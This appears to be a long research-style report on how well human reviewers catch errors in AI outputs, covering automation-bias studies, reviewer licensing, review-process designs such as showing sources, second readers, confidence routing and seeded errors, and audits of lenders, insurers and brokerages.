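Dratsch, Chen and colleagues grouped radiologists by experience in the mammogram experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did the same with nine people reading brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged for a bulging blood vessel. The table shows how often the mammogram readers chose the wrong category and how often the brain-scan readers found a wrongly flagged scan at all suspicious.

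| Experience | Mammogram wrong, AI right | Mammogram wrong, AI wrong | Scan suspicious, no AI | Scan suspicious, false AI flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 80% | 37% | 77% |
| Moderate | 19% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Very experienced | 18% | 55% | 37% | 37% |

Experience made little difference to the mammogram results when the AI was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The brain scan results look better for experts, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings, apparently three people reading ten scans each. One unusually careful reader could therefore account for much of the difference.

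Expertise may protect people less against what the AI leaves out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team with ten mammography readers. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. On healthy cases the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. All ten read the cases first without AI and then with it six weeks later, so some of the change may come from the order. In the burst pipe claim, an experienced handler might similarly reject a bad reason for denial but not notice a missing sentence.

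*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* offers the broadest support for expertise, drawn from seven studies. The four studies of specialists found no automation bias, and in three others, experts doing tasks from their own work showed a much weaker bias. People with expertise did show the bias in two further studies, where the tasks were not part of their work. For example, medical students labelled articles by topic.

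Seven studies is a small sample, and the survey's counts don't add up. It says nine studies found bias but sorts them into groups of five, two and three, which total ten. Only 12 of the 41 papers it reviewed tested systems on the experts they were meant for. Those experts had a familiar task and a stake in the answer, so a firm may get little of the benefit if it hires an expert and then gives her 80 files a day from an unfamiliar product line.

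More years in a field also don't always mean better use of AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists were more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only the AI's predictions. Among the 61 dermatologists compared on experience, this gain was unrelated to how experienced they were.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

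On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public). Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

The first pair of figures, like the pathology experts' 7% bias rate, is too low because it includes trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the AI's advice was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed it, after adjusting for differences between the groups, so the cadets still did about twice as well.

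The second pair probably doesn't measure rejection. The AI's advice was right in about half of the trials, so roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 came with correct advice, and the study counts 229 of those as rejections. But cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, so in most of the 229 trials they had presumably already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change. The experiment therefore can't show whether cadets were too slow to accept good advice.

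It is also unclear why the cadets resisted bad advice. They were better at the task than the public, who got 52% right in practice. They also knew more about AI, changed their answers less often in general and took part in 2025, three years after the public. In the statistical analysis, being a cadet predicted whether someone followed wrong advice, but practice scores and knowledge of AI did not. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the difference, but say they can't prove it.

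Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Trusting a tested adviser is usually sensible, but here the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A loan officer who learns that her bank has validated its credit model could make the same mistake. Although validation is a good reason to trust the model on average, she would still need to check an odd-looking payslip.

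### Qualified, but in something else

A licence often covers more than its holder knows well. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. With suggestions from an AI that was right in about 79% of cases, their accuracy rose to about 33%.

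Wrong suggestions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, but the physicians were right in only one case out of nine, so their accuracy had very little room to fall. Lay people doing an easier task, telling moles from melanomas, lost between 15 and 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong. The comparison is therefore weak support for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, which calls expertise a "firewall".

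Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right only on cases the AI got right, and about seven percentage points more students than physicians fit that description. However, this measure can't distinguish participants who deferred to the AI from those who simply didn't know the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and had an accuracy of 11.5% would still have a 78% chance of missing two cases where the AI gave wrong advice, assuming those cases were no harder than the others.

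The physicians' bigger problem was failing to use good advice. If the AI was right in 79 cases out of 100 and the physicians' first answers were right in 33, they must have put something else first in at least 46 cases where the AI was right. The right disease was among their top three answers about 60% of the time, so they often listed it lower down. But a reviewer who had to choose one answer would have been much less accurate than the AI.

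The physicians had no patient history and couldn't examine anyone, so they would surely do better in a clinic, but an insurer's reviewer often works from a file too. This evidence favours California's rule, which requires the clinician to be competent in the specific clinical issues, over one that accepts any doctor. A psychiatrist reviewing the denial of a spinal operation is a licensed physician but may know little more about spines than the handler.

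Brokerage rules recognise specialties to some extent. According to FINRA's *Series 24*, a registered principal's powers depend on which other exams she has passed, and the general qualification doesn't cover municipal securities or options. An AI-drafted proposal can easily combine a bond fund, an options strategy and a claim about tax, and the person who approves it may be qualified to judge only the fund.

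### Teaching reviewers how AI fails

Training is the easiest of the three to provide, and the EU AI Act already expects overseers to have it, but trained people can still be misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 physicians who had taken a course on AI, those given error-free LLM suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those given suggestions with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

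These averages include three cases with sound advice. If the second group matched the first on those, its leading diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the three cases with flawed advice. The course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

Nobody ran the same test on untrained physicians, who might have done even worse, so that result doesn't show that the training failed. Two other randomised trials also lacked an untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* recruited 60 licensed physicians, all with AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, found that cues about the AI's accuracy raised their scores by 7.6 points. Training had therefore left room for improvement, but how much it had helped is unknown.

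Courses that cover only AI may produce modest results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people follow bad advice from any confident source, teaching them how language models work addresses only part of the problem.

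A more specific lesson might work better, such as showing claims handlers 20 real summaries that omitted something important, though it could also make them suspicious of good summaries.

### What the exams examine

The Series 24, the main exam for registered principals, has 150 scored multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%. FINRA's *General Securities Principal Qualification Examination (Series 24) Content Outline* (2023) lists 45 questions on supervising a brokerage's general activities, 32 on dealing with customers, 32 on trading, 32 on investment banking and research, and nine on registration and staff. Candidates must know the approval rules for communications and the duty to recognise "red flags" and escalate them. The outline doesn't mention AI or include finding mistakes in a model's output.

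The exam may still help reviewers catch breaches of a rule or definition. In the experiment with company reports, people were worst at spotting figures that broke a definition. A principal who knows the rule on projected returns is more likely to notice a draft that breaks it, but the exam doesn't better prepare her to notice when a draft includes a pension the client doesn't have.

Actuaries come closest to having studied how models go wrong, because their exams cover statistics and predictive modelling. This training mainly prepares them for feature approval. It would help an actuary discover that a pricing model overcharges seasonal workers as a group, but not that a system misread one applicant's medical report.

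Insurance underwriters in the US generally don't need a personal licence. Many take voluntary qualifications, which teach insurance law, policy wording and how to assess risks. Studying these could help an underwriter recognise a misapplied exclusion. But the 48 underwriters in Kahneman's exercise presumably knew their work and still disagreed widely on price.

A claims clinician has passed medical or nursing exams, which test knowledge of disease and treatment. That knowledge helps the clinician judge whether a scan is necessary, but is less useful for judging whether the insurer's system had the whole record. The clinician may also never have practised in the relevant specialty.

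None of these qualifications measures the share of errors a reviewer catches. They also record what someone could do at one time, and skills may fade when a machine does part of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. But a loan officer who spends five years confirming a system's decisions could likewise lose some of her judgement while still holding her credentials.

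### What a licence does besides catching errors

A licensed reviewer may be preferable even if she catches no more errors than anyone else, because a regulator can remove her from the profession for carelessness, whereas an unlicensed claims handler who is dismissed can go to work for another insurer. This has begun to matter for AI in medicine. According to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors' regulator in England has received referrals about the misuse of AI systems, and the body that handles negligence claims against the health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

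The firm is usually liable, but a professional's duties give a harmed client a standard to cite. A doctor who has to justify a denial on medical grounds can't just say that the system recommended it.

Perhaps the best reason for requiring a licence is that it helps a reviewer say no. A physician told to sign 50 denials an hour can reply that this would put her licence at risk, and her manager can't easily dismiss that. Her licence also doesn't depend on the insurer. A registered principal is less independent, because FINRA requires a member firm to sponsor her for the exam and she can't act as a principal without a firm.

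Personal risk can also make people defensive. The loan officers in Zhejiang seemed to use the AI less well in some ways once the company judged them on defaults. A clinician who fears a complaint may approve treatment the patient doesn't need.

The value of using licensed reviewers also depends on what they cost. In the first section's 4% example, reviewers read 10,000 files and left 48 fewer errors than before. Suppose licensed reviewers cost twice as much, so the same budget covers 5,000 files chosen at random. If they catch 70% of errors instead of 60% but still spoil 2% of correct outputs, they correct 140 errors and introduce 96, leaving 44 fewer than before. If they spoil only 1%, they introduce 48 and leave 92 fewer. The case for paying more could therefore depend more on how rarely licensed reviewers spoil correct outputs than on how many errors they catch.

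### Testing licensed against unlicensed reviewers

A direct test of whether a licence matters would be a version of the missing study described earlier, in which licensed and unlicensed reviewers of similar experience read the same files. A firm that compares its senior principals with new assistants cannot separate the effect of a licence from the effect of seniority.

Researchers can't assign licences at random, but they can compare candidates who narrowly pass the exam with those who narrowly fail. Candidates who score 69% and 71% on the Series 24 know about the same amount, but only those with 71% can register. If those who pass then review better, the likely cause is the responsibility that comes with the licence. Testing how well candidates review before they begin to study, and again just before the exam, would show what the syllabus adds. AI training is easier to test because a firm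 can choose at random who takes the course this month and who takes it next year.

A study comparing groups of reviewers needs about 355 wrong outputs per group to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% detection rate from a 70% one. Ten reviewers per group, each seeing 36 wrong outputs, would be enough if all reviewers were equally good. If differences between reviewers account for just 5% of the variation in results, each group needs about 27 reviewers. Telling a 1% rate of wrongful overrides from a 2% rate takes at least 2,300 correct outputs per group, which are easy to supply when most outputs are correct.

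If licensed reviewers prove better only at spotting broken rules, a brokerage could send them the drafts that raise legal questions and have someone who has met the client review the pension records.

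## Which changes to the review process catch more errors?

The best-supported change is to show reviewers the passage in the source document behind each of the AI's claims. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer works in some experiments and fails in others. Explanations that are hard to check often just make people agree with the AI more often. A second reviewer, a lower caseload and confidence scores all help in theory, but each can fail in ways that are easy to overlook.

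Several of these changes work partly by making reviewers more suspicious of the AI. Reviewers then accept fewer of its errors but may also override more of its correct decisions, so a change helps only if the first effect outweighs the second.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In one arrangement, a loan officer reads the application and records her own decision before the system shows its recommendation, so she doesn't start from the AI's answer. She can then change her mind. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing. Other versions make people wait for the recommendation or answer questions about it.

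*To Trust or to Think* (2021) introduced forcing steps, which make people think harder about a decision, to AI-assisted decisions. It found that these steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people still followed wrong advice when they would have decided better alone. People also tended to dislike the steps that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so reviewers who don't enjoy it may benefit least, even though they need the most help.

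Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice carried a disclaimer, had its uncertain passages highlighted or only implied the answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the model, which suggests they mostly made people more suspicious.

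*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to checking a drafted proposal. In it, 214 people were given five AI-drafted pieces of work, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions group missed errors least often and the "what if" group most often, but neither differed significantly from the group given no questions, and doing both didn't help.

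Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, but after they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the group that answered those questions was less accurate than the group with no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a firm that asked its reviewers which step they preferred might choose the worse one.

Having reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's may help less than one would expect. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. The doctors who saw it first scored 85% and the others 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine points. However, the AI was very accurate, and following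 accurate advice early does little harm. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which judging first improved decisions, but describes the overall effect as unclear.

Doctors in the trial's second group pasted their own answers into the AI system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently first. Their answers still seemed to influence its analysis. A lender that uses a language model should therefore store the model's recommendation before the officer enters hers. Otherwise, the two may match only because hers influenced the model's.

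Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, because the officer has to do most of the work herself. In the doctors' trial, it added about a minute to an eleven-minute case, or a minute and a half excluding participants who ignored the instructions. It can also fail if reviewers type a quick guess to unlock the AI's answer. But it records what the reviewer would have decided alone, so the firm can count how often the AI turns a right answer into a wrong one. This was rare in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Doctors included the right kidney disease in their top three diagnoses 57.5% of the time with the AI and 37.2% without it, though the AI alone did so 77.1% of the time.

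### Explanations that make checking easier

Suppose a system's explanation for a refusal is that the applicant's finances are weak. The officer can't check this without assessing the finances herself. If the explanation is that the applicant's May payslip shows £1,900 and the lender requires £2,200, the officer can check it in seconds.

Whether explanations help seems to depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), as summarised by *AI Watchdog*, reports five studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In lending, likewise, evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm were most accurate when its stated reasons conflicted with its recommendation.

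Explanations that don't make checking easier can still appear to work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw an AI's overall advice, separate advice for each type of input, an explanation, or all of these. The AI was right 75% of the time. People responded correctly to its advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the overall advice and 66.9% when they saw all three. The fuller displays made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Agreeing more raised their scores because the AI was usually right, and someone who accepted all of its advice would have scored 75%.

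The same study allows a rough calculation of both kinds of reviewer error. Across all the displays, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They rejected a wrong answer in 9.7% of all cases and a correct one in 20.8%. They therefore caught about 39% of the AI's errors and rejected about 28% of its correct answers, which raised the error rate from 25% to about 36%.

### Showing the source

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a task close to consumer lending. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the borrower doesn't respond, a court can rule for the company by default. In Los Angeles, court staff first check whether the company has met the legal requirements, such as suing within four years of the last payment.

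Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant that finds relevant quotes and tables in the case file and confirms that they appear there before writing a recommendation based on them. The reviewer sees each recommendation beside its quotes and can open the highlighted page. The study gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each. Students with the assistant got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right than students without it, and took 25.9% less time. They saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages.

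Most of the gain came from fewer wrongful rejections. In the study, students without the assistant wrongly rejected about 144 satisfied requirements, compared with about 76 for students with it. Students with the assistant also found more of the requirements that a case failed, about 84% compared with 75%. Few of the changes discussed here improve both measures.

The 5.3-point gain is the difference between people with and without the AI. A firm deciding whether to review an AI's outputs would learn more by comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time and students using it about 93.7%. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided. The one-point improvement is uncertain, and the students were new to the work and used the assistant for only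 one session. A year-long study with the court is planned.

Sources help only if people look at them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people judged an AI's fact-checks and could open the evidence in the same window. They rated the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. So a firm should probably put evidence such as a payslip next to the AI's claim about income and keep any explanation short.

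Citations are much less useful for catching omissions, because a summary of the plumber's report can quote it accurately and still leave out the sentence about the burst pipe. The Los Angeles assistant reduces this risk by searching for evidence on each requirement in a fixed list and flagging any for which it finds none. An insurer could do the same with a list of facts that would show a leak was sudden.

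### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors, 40% remain. A second reviewer who also catches 60%, and whose misses are independent of the first's, would miss 40% of the remaining errors, or 16% of the original total.

Reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 25 of every 100 errors involve a definition that nobody at the firm understands, and that each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other 75. Each reviewer catches 60 errors, but together they miss all 25 hard ones and three of the rest. That leaves 28% of errors uncaught, compared with 16% if all their misses were independent. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 40% remain.

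What happens when the reviewers disagree also matters. The table uses the first section's example, where the AI gets 400 of 10,000 outputs wrong and each reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ones. It assumes the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Who can change an output | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 160 | 192 | 352 |
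| Either of two reviewers | 64 | 380 | 444 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 256 | 4 | 260 |

If either reviewer can change an output, the firm ends up with more errors than the 400 it started with. Requiring both to agree on a change leaves the fewest errors and adds little work, because the second reviewer reads only the 432 files that the first wants to change. It would probably work less well in practice, since a correct but unusual file may look wrong to both. It also misses 192 more of the AI's errors than letting either reviewer act. An insurer reviewing denials should let either reviewer act if it considers a missed error at least twice as bad as a wrongful override.

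Similarly, a 2001 review of mammography by Jacqueline Dinnes and colleagues found that a second reader detected 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women. The number of women called back for tests rose or fell depending on how the clinic settled disagreements between the two readers.

Evidence from hospital wards is less encouraging, largely because staff rarely check independently. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give thousands of doses of medicine at an Australian children's hospital. When the rules required two nurses to check a dose, the checks were independent only about 1% of the time. In more than 90% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Checks done this way were not clearly linked to fewer errors. A second loan officer who sees her colleague's approval on the screen is in the same position as the second nurse, so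 the firm should hide that approval from her.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Many AI systems can give a confidence score with each output, and a firm can send only the low-scoring outputs to reviewers. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests one way of estimating confidence and considers its use in financial analysis. The less confident half of the outputs contained 83% of the errors. Reviewers who caught 60% of the errors they saw would catch about half of all errors while reading half of the outputs. But 27 of the 571 outputs that the method labelled reliable were wrong, and nobody would check them under this scheme.

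Errors are hardest to find this way when the system is confident in them. A model that misreads one employer's payslips may misread them identically every time. Wang (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026) asked three small language models about 6,100 questions each on companies' financial filings, then repeated each question eight times. Wang counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. Between 15% and 23% of these answers were wrong.

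If reviewers can read 20% of the answers, choosing them by the models' own confidence signals would show them 32% to 38% of all errors, but only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. Random selection would find about 20%, so the signals were close to useless for the errors that mattered most. Wang's detector, which reads the model's internal activity, found 26% to 40% of the confident errors. A firm can build such a detector only if it runs the model itself, and has to retrain the detector for each task. The models tested were much weaker than the ones firms can now use. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be just as confident.

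The firm also has to choose a cut-off for review, which it can set using the cost rule from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* in the first section. Suppose a review costs $6 and leaves 3% of outputs wrong. If an error in a mortgage decision costs $5,000, the firm should review any output that is less than 97% likely to be correct. If an error on a small claim costs $100, the cut-off is 91%, so using a single cut-off for every product is usually a mistake. By the same rule, routing cases to poor reviewers can be pointless. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), sending cases to reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

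Telling a reviewer that the AI is unsure may change her judgement too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing problems, some with an AI's predictions for three possible causes. For the cases where the AI was mostly wrong, the results were:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
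|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% |
| A message that the AI "defers to you" | 55% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. A loan officer might similarly assume that an application has no income problem because the system showed nothing about income.

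Having an AI withhold some advice can also affect how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment on personal finance decisions, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the remaining advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less. All the advice in the experiment was sound, but in a real review queue, self-described experts might also accept more of the AI's confident errors.

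Reviewers can catch errors the AI misses by also checking some of the cases it does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food assistance. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was meant to detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

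### How long a review should take

A caseload limit caps the number of files a reviewer can receive in a day, and a minimum review time keeps the "approve" button locked for a few minutes. Neither has been well tested on people who review AI outputs. In a 2015 pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists made major misses in 10% of CT scans at their normal speed and about 27% when they had to read faster.

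Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check over a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues looked at 92 requests for default judgment and found that the court had granted all of them, including six with defects serious enough to rule it out. Students without the assistant rejected 73% of requests with such defects, but they had both a checklist and up to ten minutes, so it's unclear how much the extra time helped.

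Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of how checking time affects detection. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If a reviewer finds 60% of errors in six minutes, the model predicts that she would find 37% in three minutes and 84% in twelve. Twelve minutes from one reviewer therefore leaves the same 16% as six minutes each from two independent reviewers. By this model, a second reviewer is better than a slower one only if she notices different things.

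The best checking time is κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, *q* is the AI's error rate and *q*† is the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes of reviewer time, so *q*† is about 0.85%. A reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on each output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and about four minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases about 0.85% of outputs still go out wrong, so a more accurate AI saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its error rate falls below *q*†. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the number that get through, which is another reason to display sources.

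The model leaves out wrongful overrides. It also assumes that a reviewer will find any error given enough time, even one she doesn't know enough to recognise. A firm will choose too short a checking time if it counts only its own losses and not the customer's.

Lijo tested parts of the model on language models, not people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the true error rate was 30% but the instructions said 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified didn't help. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the West Point cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser was well tested. A firm should at least be careful about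 telling reviewers how accurate its AI is.

A caseload limit is probably better than a minimum time per file. Suppose an officer has eight hours for 60 easy files that need three minutes each and 20 hard ones that need 15. A five-minute minimum would make her spend five hours on the easy files, leaving nine minutes for each hard one. She could also meet the minimum by leaving a file open without reading it. A limit of 60 files a day would require a third more staff, but it would let her decide where to spend the extra time.

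### Planting errors

Airport screening software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. A lender or insurer could seed its review queue with errors in the same way.

Files with planted errors, and the known-correct files mixed in with them, have to look like ordinary files and reach reviewers through the same screens at unpredictable times. Planted errors should also be rare, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and a test with many planted errors could overstate how many reviewers normally catch. The firm needs a way to stop a planted decision from reaching a customer.

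If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish good review from almost worthless review, but not to detect a small improvement. Seeding 100 errors at a rate of one per hundred files takes 10,000 files. With only 20 seeded errors, the interval would be about 21 points on either side, so a handful is too few to rank individual reviewers. If reviewers differ a lot in skill, these intervals are too narrow.

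Seeded errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The simplest error to plant is a wrong digit, which people catch far more often than a broken definition. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, probably because the same number then appeared twice in the brief. It caught 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A firm can reduce this problem by copying real mistakes found through complaints and appeals, but it can't plant kinds of error it has never noticed.

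A firm can partly check how many natural errors its reviewers catch by having two of them review the same cases independently. If each finds 60 errors and 36 of these are the same, the total is probably about 60 × 60 / 36, or 100, so each reviewer finds about 60% of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. However, if neither reviewer can recognise 25 of the 100 errors, they will have about 48 in common. The formula then gives a total of 75 and a detection rate of 80%, because it leaves out the 25 errors that neither can recognise.

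Planting errors might improve detection as well as measure it. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people find more of the rare targets that followed. This was probably because people became more willing to report a target, so planting errors could also increase wrongful overrides.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's AI system recommends refusing 2,000 applicants a year, and a loan officer now spends six minutes on each, or 200 hours in total.

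Under a better process, the system would store its recommendation before the officer opened the file. She would first see only the application and documents, and would enter the applicant's monthly income and anything unusual, such as parental leave. Entering these details is quicker than making a full decision, but she still has to read the payslip. The screen would then show the recommendation, with each reason beside the document it came from. If her income figure differed from the system's, or the reasons didn't support a refusal, she would phone the applicant.

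The officer would still review every refusal, and confidence scores would affect only how long she spent on each. She might spend 25 minutes on each of the 400 least certain refusals and each of 100 others chosen at random, and ten minutes on each of the remaining 1,500. Her daily caseload would have to allow for those times.

A second officer would read every file in which the first wanted to approve the loan, without seeing her decision. If only those files got a second look, officers would soon learn that agreeing with the system was less trouble, so the second officer should also read an equal number of refusals that the first upheld. With 100 of each at ten minutes a file, the whole process would take about 492 hours. At $60 an hour, it would cost $17,500 more than before, which would be worthwhile if it prevented 14 more wrongful refusals at an average loss of $1,250 each.

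The lender could plant an error by taking an application the system had approved and lowering the income figure it had read from the payslip, so that the system recommended a refusal. The payslip in the file would still show the right amount. This would test whether officers notice misread documents, but not whether they notice when the model overestimates a borrower's risk.

If the lender planted one error per hundred refusals, it would have only 20 planted errors a year. Distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 355 planted errors per group, so a lender of this size would need to pool its results with other lenders' to learn whether the new process had worked.

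## What audits and investigations of review programmes have found

Outside examiners have found doctors spending about a second on each denial they signed, software approving customers with little supervision, and advertising that nobody had approved. They have checked much less often whether the decisions were right, and none of the examinations below measured what share of errors reviewers caught. Examiners can spot a missing or hurried review in a firm's records, but they can't find an error the reviewer missed unless someone decides the case again.

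### Reviews that hardly took place

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal company records and interviews with former employees to report on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for that diagnosis, and flags any mismatch. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

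Time records are usually weak evidence of whether a reviewer caught an error, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so these records are strong evidence that no meaningful review took place. They don't show how many of the denials were wrong, because a doctor who spent an hour on a file might also have denied the claim if the diagnosis didn't justify the test. The reporters described one patient, himself a doctor, who fought the denial of a $350 blood test until an outside reviewer ruled in his favour, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

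Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, uses simple code matching with no AI, and applies only after treatment, so it never stops anyone from getting care. The last point is true, but a patient can still end up with the bill. Cigna is probably also right that PxDx doesn't use AI, but doctors who sign a simple program's denials unread would presumably do the same with a language model's. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over PxDx to go ahead.

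In brokerage, a missing approval is the easiest failing to prove, because FINRA requires firms to keep a record of each approval. In a case that didn't involve AI, FINRA fined the online brokerage M1 Finance $850,000 in March 2024 over posts by social media influencers whom the firm had paid to promote it. About 1,700 influencers took part between 2020 and 2023, and no principal had approved their posts. FINRA also considered some of the posts misleading, but it could prove that the firm had skipped the approvals without showing that.

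FINRA's 2021 case against Robinhood, another online brokerage, did involve automation. Robinhood used programs it called "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, with only limited oversight by its principals. FINRA examined the approvals and found that Robinhood had accepted thousands of customers who didn't meet its own criteria or whose answers should have raised doubts. Some had said they were under 21 but had more than three years' experience of trading options. FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for these and several other failings. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

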